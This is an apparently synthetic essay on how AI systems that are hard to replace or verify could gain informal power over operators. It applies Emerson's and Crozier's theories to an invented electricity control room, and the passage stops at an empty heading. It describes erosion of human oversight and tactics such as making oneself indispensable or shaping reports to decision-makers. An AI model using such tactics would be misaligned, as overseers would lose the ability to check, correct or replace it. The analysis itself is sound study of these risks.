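# Informal power of AI systems that become hard for humans to replace or check

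## Formal authority, informal power and dependence

Informal power is influence over what other people do that goes beyond any formal right to direct them. Executive secretaries, accountants, attendants in mental hospitals and even prison inmates often have some. Sociologists have studied this kind of influence for more than sixty years. It now matters in practice for artificial intelligence because organisations have started to use AI systems for work that much else depends on, such as scheduling power stations or monitoring a grid for faults. An organisation may keep every right over such a system, including the right to switch it off, and still be unable to use those rights, because nobody else can do the work or nobody can tell whether the system did it well.

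The operator of an AI system is the organisation or staff that use it and answer for its results. The provider is the company that develops, hosts or updates it.

### Power and the right to command

Most definitions of power go back to the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization, Part III. Economy and Society*, Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that one party to a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". That probability can rest on almost anything, including charm and skill in debate. Weber found the concept too broad for precise analysis, so he also defined a narrower one, *Herrschaft* (translated as "imperative control"), as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content.

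A monopoly can have power without authority. A big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has power over them, but on Weber's account it has no authority over them until its managers can give them orders and expect obedience because they are orders, whatever they contain. He admitted that the line blurs in practice, with many steps between ordinary debt and debt slavery. The sole supplier of a system its customers cannot do without is in much the same position as the bank.

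Formal authority is the recognised right to decide. Over a machine, it includes the right to overrule the machine or switch it off. Someone can hold this right and still be disobeyed, as an officer is when troops mutiny. Economists use the term "real authority" for effective control over decisions, whoever holds the formal right. In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) applies Weber's distinction to companies that deploy AI and argues that leverage inside the firm moves to whoever sets an AI system's objectives and permissions. The argument is plausible, but Shariff, an independent researcher, has not yet run the pilot study that would test the framework.

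*Automatic Authorities* (2024), a philosophy paper, distinguishes the power to bring about a result from power over somebody else. Talk of "powerful" AI easily blurs the two. Informal power, as discussed here, is power over somebody else. A new system may increase a company's power to do its work while somebody outside gains power over the company.

### Emerson's rule

People in an organisation can readily say who has power in it. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Power* describes a study in which the organisation theorists Gerald Salancik and Jeffrey Pfeffer had managers rank 21 managers, and found virtually no disagreement about the top five and the bottom five. The American sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, distrusted rankings of this sort. He treated power as a property of the relation between two parties. X may dominate Y and defer to Z, so "X has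 power" is empty unless one says over whom.

He built the relation out of dependence. Let A and B be persons or groups. B's dependence on A rises with the value that B puts on what A can grant or withhold, and falls with B's chances of getting it elsewhere. The cost of going elsewhere counts too: a substitute that exists but would ruin the buyer hardly reduces dependence at all. Emerson wrote of direct and inverse proportion, yet he claimed only the directions and left the exact function to be settled by experiment. A's power over B is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. His rule equates the two, and because it applies in both directions it takes a pair of equations:

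P(A over B) = D(B on A)

P(B over A) = D(A on B)

One party has power over another when the other depends on it. For example, a lender can dictate more to a home builder the more the builder wants the house and the fewer other lenders there are. People can also depend on someone for help with a problem, not just for money or goods. In his study of French factories, Michel Crozier traced informal power to the ability to solve problems that others could not predict or handle.

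Power in this sense is a potential that becomes visible only when A demands something B does not want, so a long and friendly relationship with a supplier is not evidence that the supplier lacks power. A party can also gain power without seeking it. Emerson imagined two children who have only each other to play with, until a third child befriends the first but not the second. Only the first child now has another playmate, and Emerson predicted that this child would slowly come to dominate the pair's games, without either of them necessarily understanding why.

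The equation is a premise, so only its consequences can be tested. Emerson reports two experiments consistent with them. People conformed more to a group when they placed more value on what it offered, and less when other groups were more accepting of them. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Relationship Between Perceived Position Power*, a survey of 53 managers, those who depended more on others reported less power in their positions. The survey is weak support because it measured how much power managers believed they had, not what they could get done.

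### Dependence in both directions

Each party to a relation usually needs something from the other. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013) infer in *More than a Metaphor* that power is not zero-sum, since A and B can each have power over the other at once. Emerson measured the imbalance as A's power over B minus B's power over A. Suppose, on an arbitrary scale, that two firms depend on each other to degree 2 and another two to degree 9. The imbalance is zero in both pairs, but each firm in the second pair can make its partner do almost anything short of closing down, while either firm in the first pair could easily leave.

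Later writers therefore distinguish the gap between two parties' dependence on each other from the total. Gulati and Sytch (2007) call the gap "dependence asymmetry" and the total "joint dependence". They recount Casciaro and Piskorski's argument that joint dependence helps the weaker firm by giving it better means of overcoming a stronger partner's resistance to a merger. An AI provider with one large customer is in a very different position from a provider with ten thousand small ones, even if every customer needs the product equally badly.

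Emerson expected unbalanced relations to be unstable, because the stronger party, A, tends to use its advantage and the weaker party, B, then looks for relief. B can shift the balance by coming to care less about what A supplies or by finding other sources of it. B can also make A value the relation more, typically by offering status or money, or combine with A's other dependents so that A has nowhere else to turn. Emerson distinguished these from cost reduction, in which B changes its own values until compliance no longer hurts, but remains just as dependent on A. Staff who learn to prefer whatever a system proposes would be an example.

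In this theory, authority is power that a group has granted and limited. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty support the demand. If the dean told the professor to polish the dean's car, they would support the professor instead. Informal power has no such agreed limits and extends as far as the other side's dependence.

Pfeffer and Salancik extended the idea from people to firms in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), which founded resource dependence theory. They argued that a firm's environment consists of other organisations with their own interests, and that any of these can constrain the firm if it controls something vital to it, such as money, materials, information or social legitimacy. How much a firm spends on something is a poor guide to how vital it is. Electricity is a small part of an office's costs, but most offices cannot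 work without it. The theory's record is mixed. Wry and colleagues examined every study that cited the book in 29 leading journals between 1978 and 2011, and found that the vast majority cited it ceremonially, in passing references to "resources" or "power". But the hypotheses that researchers drew from it about mergers, joint ventures and shared board members have largely held up.

### An invented control room

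In this invented example, a regional electricity company balances its network from a control room. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, so somebody must decide which power stations run and how hard. A team of human schedulers used to do this. Now an AI system reads the demand, the weather and the state of each plant, works out a schedule and sends it to the power stations. It also reads the sensors along the lines and raises an alarm when it detects a fault. Two controllers work each shift, and the company's written rules let them change or reject any schedule, or switch the system off. An outside provider built the system, hosts it and updates it.

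An AI agent is software that takes in information about its surroundings, weighs possible actions against a goal or policy that someone has set, and then acts or proposes an action. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reviews research on power grids and describes a shift from older AI models, which forecast demand or optimised a plan, to agents built on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text. These agents can interpret a request in ordinary language, look up knowledge about the grid, call separate mathematical solvers and coordinate the steps of a longer task.

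Some designers let agents propose actions but never execute them. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), which deals with data centres and the optical networks and energy systems around them, defines agents this way and concludes that they do not replace human authority. Humans do keep formal authority under this design, but the paper's own case for agents gives reason to doubt that they can refuse a proposal in practice. It argues that there are too many variables, and too little time, for people to manage these systems reliably in real time. If so, the people who approve the proposals are badly placed to come up with a better one in the minutes they have.

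The control-room system both operates the grid and monitors it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and intervening. Operating a critical system means deciding and intervening, as the scheduling does. Monitoring it means sensing and reporting, as the alarms do, and leaving the decision to somebody else. When scheduling stops, power stations receive no new instructions and everyone soon knows. A monitoring failure can be harder to notice, because the room may just stay quiet, as it does when the grid is healthy. Since one system does both jobs, controllers who doubt a schedule have to get much of their evidence from the system that drew it up.

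### Four questions about the control room

People often treat four questions about the controllers' position as one: whether the system is hard to replace, whether it is hard to check, whether this changes what the operators do, and whose goals the change serves.

How easily the company can replace the system depends on what Emerson called alternatives. Suppose the old schedulers have retired and a rival provider would need a year to connect its own product. The replacement cost, meaning everything the company would lose by switching to another system or to people, is then very high. If the company instead runs the network by hand one day a month, it has a fallback, meaning a tested way of continuing without the AI system, and is less dependent on it. The written rules are the same in both cases, so they don't show how dependent the company is.

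How hard a system is to check is a separate matter from how hard it is to replace. A schedule might take hours to compute and minutes to verify, which would make the system hard to replace but easy to check. Or two providers might offer interchangeable fault detectors while the controllers have no way to tell which one misses more faults. But poor checking makes a second supplier less useful than the market would suggest, because a company that cannot judge either product has little basis for switching.

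Being hard to replace or check does not by itself give a system influence. If the controllers run the grid just as they would have anyway, the system has not influenced them, however much they need it. It does influence them if, for example, they postpone repairs to a line because the schedule leaves no slack and they are afraid to override it. Controllers who follow a schedule because they can see that it is good are taking sound advice. If that counted as submission, every competent tool would count as having power over its users. The system's power is clearer when controllers disagree with the schedule but follow it anyway.

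There are several reasons to expect such cases. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) suggests that AI systems may acquire informal authority simply because users believe them more competent, whether or not they are. Habit may also give them authority. Weber used the word "discipline" only for prompt, automatic obedience that comes from habituation, and a controller who has approved ten thousand schedules may be close to this. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security research on critical infrastructure, gives speed as another reason, because a system that acts faster than people can review may have done something irreversible before anyone objects. It concludes that nominal authority may not guarantee effective control during an incident. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) accepts more autonomy in critical infrastructure only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take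 over in time. The company's written rules cannot ensure any of this unless the two controllers can still run the grid.

Weber's definition presupposes a will, which scheduling software may not have. Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach that goal. The entity can be a person or a company, and they allow that an AI may count as one too if it behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way, without needing to settle whether it is conscious. Delaying the repairs may serve the provider's ends, if a stretched company is less likely to change suppliers. It may also serve the company's own managers, if they wanted to cut the maintenance budget without saying so. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* warns that AI can mask where control lies, and that providers can keep more influence than they publicly acknowledge while human operators bear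 a disproportionate share of the blame for failures.

Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, apply Emerson's theory to AI systems that keep a full record of their dealings with a person who cannot reconstruct it alone. They expect that the firm behind the AI will usually be the one to gain power. Their argument is conceptual and about consumers, and its propositions are still untested, but a company whose operating history is stored on its provider's servers is in a similar position. It is also possible that nobody gains power. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without any AI acquiring it. The controllers may end up deferring to a schedule that serves no one's purposes particularly well.

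## Power from control over uncertainty: Crozier's factory study

Emerson's rule ties power to dependence, but it does not explain how people come to depend on a colleague who has no authority over them. The French sociologist Michel Crozier found one explanation in the workshops of the state tobacco monopoly, where mechanics with no formal authority had more power over the machine operators than the supervisors did.

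### The plants and the people in them

Musselin (2024), in *Michel Crozier*, dates the start of the survey to 1956. In *O Fenômeno Burocrático* (the Portuguese edition of his 1963 book, titled *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* in English), Crozier disguised the organisation as "Industrial Monopoly". It had thirty plants across France, with about 10,000 workers and more than 2,000 office staff and managers. Another branch of the state sold the product and cared mainly about the tax revenue. Production costs were small beside that revenue, so the plants faced little pressure to become more efficient. Crozier considered this a natural experiment because, with so little outside pressure, life in a plant would depend on the relations among the people in it, and he could observe those relations as if enlarged.

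After a month-long pilot in a provincial plant, Crozier's team studied three plants in and around Paris closely, and later covered about two-thirds of the thirty plants in less depth. In the three Paris plants they watched the work and interviewed one production worker in six (129 people), half of the maintenance men, the supervisors and the managers, then discussed the results with each group. Musselin describes Crozier's method as listening to people at every level and expecting them to surprise him, rather than starting from hypotheses and checking them. He was surprised by how much each individual maintenance man mattered. Because he had underestimated this, his sample did not let him compare the small groups of operators around each one.

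Each plant employed 350 to 400 people. Two-thirds of the production workers were women, and the law reserved most of the jobs for war widows, war orphans, disabled veterans and retired soldiers. Each workshop had 60 to 130 production workers and one supervisor, who kept the records of output and materials and moved people between machines when somebody was ill or a machine stopped. It also had about a dozen maintenance men, who had passed difficult entrance examinations and answered to the plant's technical engineer instead of the supervisor. In most workshops, each maintenance man had sole charge of adjusting, maintaining and repairing three machines.

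### What the rules left open

Rules settled almost everything else. Head office negotiated the production norms with the unions and applied them in every plant, and the workers paced themselves so well that they nearly always reached the norm and never exceeded it. Seniority decided who did which job. A vacancy went to the longest-serving volunteer, and if nobody volunteered, the newest worker had to take it. The unions had won this rule more than fifty years earlier and still defended it fiercely. A plant director could not choose whom to hire, dismiss or promote, or who would work on which machine. He could do little more than grant a day's leave or make allowances for poor raw material. Crozier called the director's authority both absolute and paralysed. One worker told the interviewers that the plant ran on habit and would probably carry on if everybody left.

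The seniority code covered who had to move when a machine was out of action for long, but no rule could determine when a machine would stop or how long the repair would take. The raw material varied in quality, which made the machines hard to keep in adjustment, and managers and workers agreed that breakdowns were too frequent. An operator whose machine had stopped had to wait for one particular mechanic, and her supervisor could not give him orders. Nobody moved between the three groups during a career, so the supervisor had no experience as a mechanic and probably could not judge whether a repair really needed all afternoon.

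Breakdowns were almost the only gap in the rules, but supervisors and workers also often agreed tacitly to ignore the letter of the seniority code so that production could go on. They quarrelled when one side later refused to return the favour. But stoppages set off many of these quarrels, because each long stoppage forced a reshuffle of posts. Workers who complained more about stoppages and poor maintenance were also more likely to complain about how the plant applied the seniority code.

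### What the interviews found

Relations between production workers and supervisors were friendly and did not matter much to either side. Nearly half of the workers did not agree that supervisors were important to running the workshop, and only about one in five called their own supervisor strict. Supervisors could neither reward nor punish anyone, so workers had little reason to fear them or seek their favor.

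Production workers had tense relations with the maintenance men, as one would expect between subordinates and a boss. The interviewers asked 92 workers in the production workshops whether the mechanics tried to repair a broken machine as fast as possible. A third said the mechanics did what they could, 55% said it depended on the man, and 12% said the mechanics did not do what they should. Many thought the mechanics had too little to do and were paid too much. One woman said that the workers depended on the mechanics, and that the mechanics were the ones who gave the orders. Yet three-quarters of the workers in these workshops claimed to get on well with their own mechanic.

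Crozier explained the contradiction by comparing two jobs. Operators ran the machines and dealt with the mechanics all day. Receivers, who took the finished product off the machines, and labourers, who fed them, had no direct dealings with the mechanics. Among the operators, 45% thought the mechanics did what they could and only 5% thought they did not care. Among the receivers and labourers, 25% held each view. He concluded that the operators had to suppress their resentment to keep working with the mechanics, while their colleagues could voice it for them. In support, he noted that operators complained more than receivers about the technical service in general and about their workload. An operator who could not bear the situation could also become a receiver for slightly less pay, and many receivers had done so.

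The explanation is clever, but it rests on 58 people and is hard to refute, since Crozier counts both complaint and the lack of complaint as signs of tension. The operators may also have had a better opinion of the mechanics because they saw them work. Crozier also considered whether the tension was really between women and men, since most operators were women and the mechanics were men. He thought this played some part, but the male labourers answered much as the female receivers did.

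Almost half of the maintenance men doubted the supervisors' competence. A third of the supervisors doubted the maintenance men's, and another 29% would not answer. When interviewers asked the supervisors whether the maintenance men undermined their authority over the production workers, 17% agreed and more than a third refused to reply. Supervisors who got on badly with the maintenance men were also unhappier with their own position, while the maintenance men were not much troubled by the conflict. The supervisors' percentages are rough because the three plants had only about thirty supervisors, but the pattern fits a relationship in which the supervisors needed the maintenance men much more than the maintenance men needed them.

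The researchers felt the maintenance men's influence themselves. These men often led the local union branches, and Crozier's contacts with the unions had come through them, so he spent the preparatory fortnight at the first plant getting to know the production workers instead. The maintenance men took offence and boycotted the survey. They gave way only after their colleagues at the second plant agreed to take part. There, the team had first called all the maintenance men to a meeting and explained its plans. Crozier attributed the success to respecting the workshop's real hierarchy.

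Asking people to rank jobs by importance may not reveal this kind of influence. When the interviewers asked which job mattered most to the running of the plant, 29% of production workers named the director and only 2% the maintenance men. Crozier described the maintenance men's power as hidden and illegitimate, which may be why so few of the workers who felt it every day named them. His evidence that others depended on the maintenance men is stronger than his evidence that the maintenance men had power over them, because he recorded attitudes but did not time repairs or list what operators or supervisors gave the maintenance men that they would otherwise have refused.

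### How the maintenance men protected their position

Crozier concluded from his two field studies, of the tobacco plants and of a large accounting office in Paris, that people whose influence rests on something only they can handle try to become indispensable. They keep their working arrangements secret and the basis of their power inaccessible, uncertain and even irrational to everybody else. Retellings of the factory study usually add that the maintenance men had made the machines' blueprints disappear, and that it was a serious offence for an operator to tinker with her own machine. In Emerson's terms, both practices removed alternatives to the maintenance men. With the blueprints, another mechanic could have learnt the work, and an operator allowed to fix a simple fault would not have had to wait for them.

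The maintenance men also kept a united front. Crozier's team held a discussion with seven of them, most of whom had been less enthusiastic about their trade in private than their colleagues, and showed them their own results. The seven did not dispute the figures, but they let the most indignant among them speak for the official view and seemed to approve of it, although they knew that the researchers knew better.

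The maintenance men and the technical engineer also had reason to dislike change. Crozier's chapter *The Bureaucratic System of Organization* describes them as committed to their work and more practical than anyone else in the plants, but also as staunch conservatives and natural enemies of anyone who wanted to reform the system. A reform might have made breakdowns rarer or given the repairs to someone else. Skilled people who do a job well can therefore have the most to lose if someone finds a simpler way to do it.

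### From the workshop to a general claim

Crozier extends his argument from these workshops to organisations in general, starting with how rules weaken ordinary bosses. When rules fix what each person does, where he works and when he gets promoted, a superior can no longer treat one subordinate better than another. He has nothing to offer or threaten them with, so his power over them shrinks. Subordinates also lose their hold over him, because they have little left that they can choose to do or refuse.

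Some decisions are not settled in advance by any rule. People on the spot could play favourites if they made these decisions, so the organisation moves them up to managers whom the people affected cannot easily reach. The distance that protects these managers also means that they decide about problems they do not know at first hand, while the staff who know the problems have no right to decide.

Even so, rules and distant managers cannot deal with everything. French civil servants used to demonstrate this with the *grève du zèle*, a strike in which they followed every regulation to the letter and so brought work almost to a halt. A few events stay unpredictable, and whoever can deal with them gains power over everyone whose work they disrupt, because that person can give or withhold help. The maintenance men had their privileges because nobody could make a rule about breakdowns. *The Bureaucratic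 System of Organization* calls this kind of power "parallel power" because it develops beside the official hierarchy and usually outside it.

### Why fewer uncertainties can mean more power

Crozier argued that when an organisation removes most of its uncertainties, the people who control those that remain have more informal power. This parallel power, he wrote, "increases in direct ratio to its rarity". He added that in many French public agencies, a low-ranking employee could have the decisive word in important matters merely because he happened to be in the one spot the regulations had missed.

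Emerson's equations help explain why. In a hypothetical workshop, a mechanic decides how soon to repair a machine, while the supervisor decides who gets the pleasant jobs and who gets promoted. The supervisor needs the mechanic, but the mechanic also needs the supervisor, who may pass him over for promotion if he leaves machines broken. Then a new rule assigns pleasant jobs and promotions by seniority. The supervisor needs repairs as much as before, but the mechanic no longer needs anything from him. The imbalance between them has grown, although the mechanic's job has not changed.

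The ratio should not be taken literally. Crozier measured neither quantity, and he did not compare organisations with many open uncertainties to those with few. The three plants he knew best all worked under the same rules. His claim also concerns each remaining holder of power, so the total amount of informal power might well fall while a few people become much harder to resist. When a rule or a machine removes the last uncertainty, the power that depended on it disappears.

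People who depend on someone with no official authority over them resent his advantages as unfair privileges, and they demand more rules and central control to get rid of them. This tends to make matters worse. The new rules work if they reach the source of the privilege, but if they only remove discretion from everybody else, they strengthen the people they were meant to restrain.

This means that automating the control room's routine work and regulating its staff closely could concentrate the company's dependence around the few problems that the controllers cannot handle themselves, such as a fault that only the AI system can detect. The company would not necessarily become less dependent overall.

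### Where the expert's power ends

Parallel power usually belongs to experts, because nobody can prescribe their work in detail. According to *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, they are strongest in organisations that regulate everybody else tightly, but only as long as their own task cannot be rationalised. Once someone can write the task down as instructions, other people can learn it, a manager can check it, and the expert has to follow rules like other employees.

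An expert's success can therefore undermine his position. A mechanic who works out why a machine jams, and explains it, makes the plant more productive and himself easier to replace. This gives him a motive for secrecy even if he bears nobody ill will. For the same reason, an employer can reduce its dependence on him by paying for documentation and training.

This limit on an expert's power applies only if somebody wants the task written down and can do the writing, and the tobacco monopoly had little financial reason to try. Someone else must also be able to use the instructions. If a provider gave the electricity company a full description of its scheduling system that none of the company's staff could follow, the company would be just as dependent on the provider as before.

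### Bargaining games

Crozier and the sociologist Erhard Friedberg later published a more general theory in *Actors and Systems* (1980; French original 1977). They treat an organisation as a solution to the problem of getting people with conflicting interests to work together. They illustrate the problem with two prisoners whom the police question separately. If both keep silent, each gets a year in prison. If only one informs on the other, he goes free and the other gets twenty years. If both inform, each gets ten. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and get ten years when they could have had one.

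An organisation escapes this trap by setting up what Crozier and Friedberg call a game. Players still pursue their own interests, but the game limits what they can win or lose, and anyone who wants to keep playing has to contribute to the common result. A maintenance man could be slow or brusque, for example, but he had to repair the machines eventually, because his privileges depended on the plant producing something. The rules leave players several strategies to choose from.

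Uncertainty is the basic resource in this bargaining. Some of it is objective, or natural. It comes from technology, markets and other conditions that nobody can change in the short run, and those who can cope with it start with an advantage. An organisation also creates artificial uncertainty through the way it distributes authority, channels information and sets legal constraints. For example, a manager gains bargaining power if he alone knows next year's budget, or if nobody can take his approval for granted. Crozier and Friedberg argue that artificial uncertainties can counterbalance the objective ones, and that bargaining cannot start without some artificial uncertainty.

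The distinction separates two features of the tobacco plants that the earlier study had treated as one. The machine breakdowns were objective, but management had decided that each machine would have only one mechanic and that the mechanic would take no orders from the workshop supervisor. Management could have changed this arrangement without improving the machines. *Actors and Systems* also warns that an organisation that tries too hard to suppress natural power may have to raise artificial power to an unbearable level, while one that does not try hard enough ends up with a maze of privileges.

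Musselin explains that a "strategy", in Crozier's sense, is something the analyst reconstructs from what people do and the constraints they work under, and that the people themselves are rarely conscious of it. This answers critics who accused Crozier of treating people as self-interested schemers. A mechanic could make himself indispensable without planning to. Whether AI systems can have strategies even in this weak sense is a separate question, but the definition does not require evidence of deliberate planning.

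Crozier and Friedberg assumed that automatic devices would handle problems without uncertainty, which they held were not really human problems, and that people would bargain over the rest. That assumption has aged badly. The AI system in the control room now does work they expected people to do, making schedules from uncertain forecasts of demand and weather. Their theory can still be used to identify who depends on that work, but it was not designed to determine who gains power when a machine handles the uncertainty.

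### How far the French case carries

Crozier derived his theory from French public bodies, so it may not apply outside France. He thought the rules multiplied because people feared depending personally on a superior, and he called this fear a cultural trait. In a country where employees take orders more easily, organisations might never adopt so many rules, and so their mechanics might never gain this much power.

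Crozier conceded part of this in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*. He wrote that the "specifically French nature" of the data limited the model, and offered the model as a starting point for finding out which patterns other bureaucracies share. He expected some bureaucracies to be rigid in different ways. For instance, he thought that an organisation might keep adding layers of control where people submit to authority but resist it passively.

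By 1980 Crozier was less modest. He and Friedberg recalled that they had started with American theories of organisation, which did not work in France. They came to think this failure revealed a fundamental weakness in the theories, even as accounts of American organisations. This does not quite answer the objection, because by the same standard a French theory must also work elsewhere. Musselin reports that Crozier's research centre went on to study the electricity company EDF, local government and the market for household appliances. This suggests that looking for uncertainties and the people who control them is a useful method well beyond bureaucracy. But these studies did not test the rarity paradox, and most of the cases were again French.

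A more serious difficulty is that the monopoly was sheltered from competition. Crozier valued this shelter because it let him see power relations with little outside interference, but it also removed most of the pressures that would have kept the maintenance men in check. A private manufacturer losing money to breakdowns could have hired a second team of mechanics, paid an outside firm or bought more reliable machines. The breakdowns would have been just as unpredictable, but the people who repaired the machines would have had competitors. So control over an uncertainty brings power only when those who suffer from it cannot easily get help elsewhere. This condition held so completely in the tobacco plants that Crozier hardly needed to state it, but strategic contingencies theory later made it explicit.

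## What makes one part of an organisation powerful

The organisation theorist David Hickson came across Crozier's idea in a footnote in an American textbook, which mentioned a forthcoming French book that would trace power to control over areas of uncertainty. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989), Hickson recalls proposing to the University of Alberta that a team develop and test the idea. Five researchers spent two years on the project and added ideas from David Mechanic and Joan Woodward to Crozier's. They published their theory as *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971).

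Hickson and colleagues asked why some departments have more power than others, whereas most earlier writers had asked how one person gets power over another, usually a superior over a subordinate. Hickson and colleagues treated an organisation as a system of departments that need each other's work, and looked for the sources of power in how the organisation divides that work. They used "contingency" to mean something that one department's work depends on and another department's work affects.

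### Why coping with uncertainty is not enough

A brewery can't be sure of its supplies, its machinery or its sales. A department copes with one of these uncertainties when it handles the problem well enough that other departments can work as if the matter were settled. O'Byrne's thesis on power between departments describes three ways of coping. Prevention stops the trouble from arising, such as when a brewery's sales department signs pubs to long contracts. Information gives others time to prepare, so the department could forecast next month's orders. Absorption deals with the trouble once it has come, such as by finding new buyers when the old ones cancel.

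A department gains power by coping with a problem, so if a bad harvest ruins hops everywhere and no department can do anything about it, none of them gains power. Dulz (1976) points out in *Characteristics of Perceived Environmental Uncertainty, Task Interdependence and Their Relationship to Subunit* that other people must also notice the coping before it leads to power. A department that prevents every crisis may therefore gain little power, because it can look as if it has nothing to do.

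A department that copes well still has no power unless something important depends on it. Hickson and colleagues called this condition centrality and divided it into two parts. Pervasiveness is how many other departments a department's work connects with. Immediacy is how soon the organisation's main work suffers if the department stops. A finance department is pervasive because everyone needs a budget, but production can usually continue for a while without a new one. A purchasing department may deal with very few colleagues, but a factory with small stocks of materials will soon have to stop production if nobody orders more.

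Substitutability is how easily someone or something else could do the same work. Medcof (1997), in *Strategic Contingencies and Power in Networks of Internationally Dispersed R&D Facilities*, counts alternatives inside and outside the firm, provided they cost about the same. This applies Emerson's point about alternatives to departments. Hickson and colleagues, like Crozier, expected people to become easier to replace once their work is routine. O'Byrne's example of this is preventive maintenance in the tobacco plants.

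Control over what other departments need comes from these factors in combination. Suppose a company bases most of its decisions on weather forecasts. Its forecasters cope with uncertainty and their work is central, but they have little power if several other firms sell forecasts that are just as good. The only employee who can repair the company's antique delivery van is irreplaceable, but he has little power because his work isn't central. A payroll office is central, but if it only applies rules that any competent clerk could learn, it copes with hardly any uncertainty. Adding up a department's scores on the factors would therefore be misleading, because a very low score on one can cancel high scores on the others.

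### Tests in breweries, clinics and universities

The Alberta team tested the theory in small breweries and then in packaging factories, which all had the same easily understood departments. They collected data by several methods and published the results as *Structural Conditions of Intraorganizational Power* (Hinings, Hickson and colleagues, 1974). According to Dulz, they studied seven manufacturing firms and found that no single factor correlated strongly with power, though all contributed in combination. Coping with uncertainty mattered most. O'Byrne ranks immediacy second, followed by non-substitutability and then pervasiveness. Dulz gives the same order but leaves out immediacy.

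The result fits the claim that the factors have to combine, but seven firms are too few to show which factor generally matters most. Production was the most powerful department in the Alberta team's firms, whereas the sociologist Charles Perrow had found that sales was in the firms he studied. Dulz suspected that the firms faced different environments, which neither study had described.

Later studies mostly agree that coping with uncertainty gives a unit power, but they disagree about the other factors. Cohen and Lachman (1988) examined 27 units in nine Israeli health clinics. Units had more power if they coped with uncertainty and if their work connected them to many other units. Once the researchers allowed for these two factors, being hard to replace made no significant difference. They suggested that the way work flows through a clinic might explain some of the differences between their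 results and those of other studies. If this finding held for AI systems, a system could still influence a company that was able to replace it, but nine clinics are thin evidence for that.

For his own study, Dulz asked the chief executive and the heads of sales, manufacturing and engineering at each of twelve small manufacturing firms to rate the departments and their surroundings. He found no significant link between a department's power and how uncertain its task or environment seemed. This doesn't contradict the theory, because a department can face uncertainty without coping with it. The executives considered the most critical department to be the most powerful as well, though they may have inferred one rating from the other.

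Dulz also suggested that a department with a turbulent environment stands out when everything else is calm, but not when everything is turbulent. This resembles Crozier's claim that the power gained from controlling an uncertainty grows as the remaining uncertainties become rarer. Dulz inferred this from correlations and did not test it directly, but the data came from competing manufacturers rather than a sheltered French monopoly like the one Crozier studied.

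Opinions about power are easier to collect than evidence of its effects. In 1974, Salancik and Pfeffer published a study of the University of Illinois that provides such evidence. Dulz reports that departments' budgets there were more closely related to their power than to their workload, national rank or number of staff. The powerful departments were mainly those that brought in outside grants and contracts.

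Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, changed the theory before testing it. In the original, a department's coping, centrality and non-substitutability give it control over contingencies, and that control gives it power. Saunders treated control as a moderating variable, which strengthens or weakens the link between the other factors and power. A department might then cope very well with a central problem but gain little power, because somebody else controls whether and how others benefit. Questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities partially supported this version. If Saunders is right, a company needs to know who can turn on, ration or change an AI system's help, as well as how good that help is.

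Ahituv and Carmi (2007) added information as a factor in the theory and distinguished the information a unit produces from the information it passes on. They measured a unit's power by its reputation and by its participation in decisions. Information affected power both directly and through the kind of work the unit did. The unit's size mattered in only one case, and neither the number of employees in the whole organisation nor its industry mattered. A small unit can therefore be influential in a very large organisation if it has information that others need.

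A person who passes on information can decide an outcome by choosing what to pass on. O'Byrne recounts Andrew Pettigrew's 1972 study of a dispute over replacing a company's computer equipment. A gatekeeper handled information passing between the rival camps inside the firm, the outside suppliers and the board. He passed on favourable information about one option and unfavourable information about the others, and his side won. A board choosing between AI providers today also depends on somebody to tell it how well the present system works. If that person relies on the system's own reports, the system has an advantage before the board begins its discussion.

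The most damaging evidence comes from Ran Lachman (1989), who applied the Alberta team's method to the same departments twice within two years. O'Byrne reports that the factors matched the distribution of power both times. But once Lachman allowed for each department's initial power, changes in the factors did not predict its later power, and past power was the best predictor. Lachman speculated that coping, centrality and non-substitutability might be signs of power rather than its sources. A powerful department can often get itself central work and prevent anyone else from learning it, much as Crozier's maintenance men did with the blueprints.

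Two years may also have been too short a gap. O'Byrne suggests that people are slow to revise their view of which departments matter, so a department's power may lag behind changes in its work. In either case, the factors describe where dependence lies today better than they forecast who will have power after a change. This matters for AI because people want to forecast the change.

### Who decides which problems are critical

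In *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, the sociologist Stewart Clegg called the theory one of managerial influence that takes the surrounding context of power for granted. Hickson and colleagues explained how a department gains power by solving a critical problem, but they did not explain the earlier decision about what the organisation is for, which determines which problems are critical.

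For example, O'Byrne describes how university faculties with many students thought student numbers should determine budgets, while those that brought in outside grants thought grants should. In one case, a powerful department had benefited from a rule that tied money to enrolment. Then enrolment shifted sharply towards weaker faculties, which, according to the theory, should have gained power. Instead, those who already had power changed what counted as critical, through a directive that cut the link between enrolment and budgets.

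Cathy Enz developed this point by trying to combine the theory with her own account of how values affect power. She argued that departments gain power when their values resemble those of senior management, and that power depends on defining the unknowns rather than coping with them. If she is right, two departments could cope equally well with equally central problems and still differ greatly in influence.

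Clegg is right about where the theory stops, but the factors are still useful. Some problems are hard for managers to dismiss. An electricity company's managers can decide that customer complaints don't matter much, but they cannot decide that supply need not match demand, so whoever keeps the two in balance will be critical whatever the managers believe. The importance of other problems depends on what the company chooses to reward or punish. Forecasting errors become critical if it rewards its control room for cheap power, and faults on the line become critical if it punishes every outage. An AI system could therefore become more or less important overnight because a board or regulator changed a target. A useful analysis has to identify who sets these targets and whether they rely on the system to find out what is going wrong.

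### The control room, factor by factor

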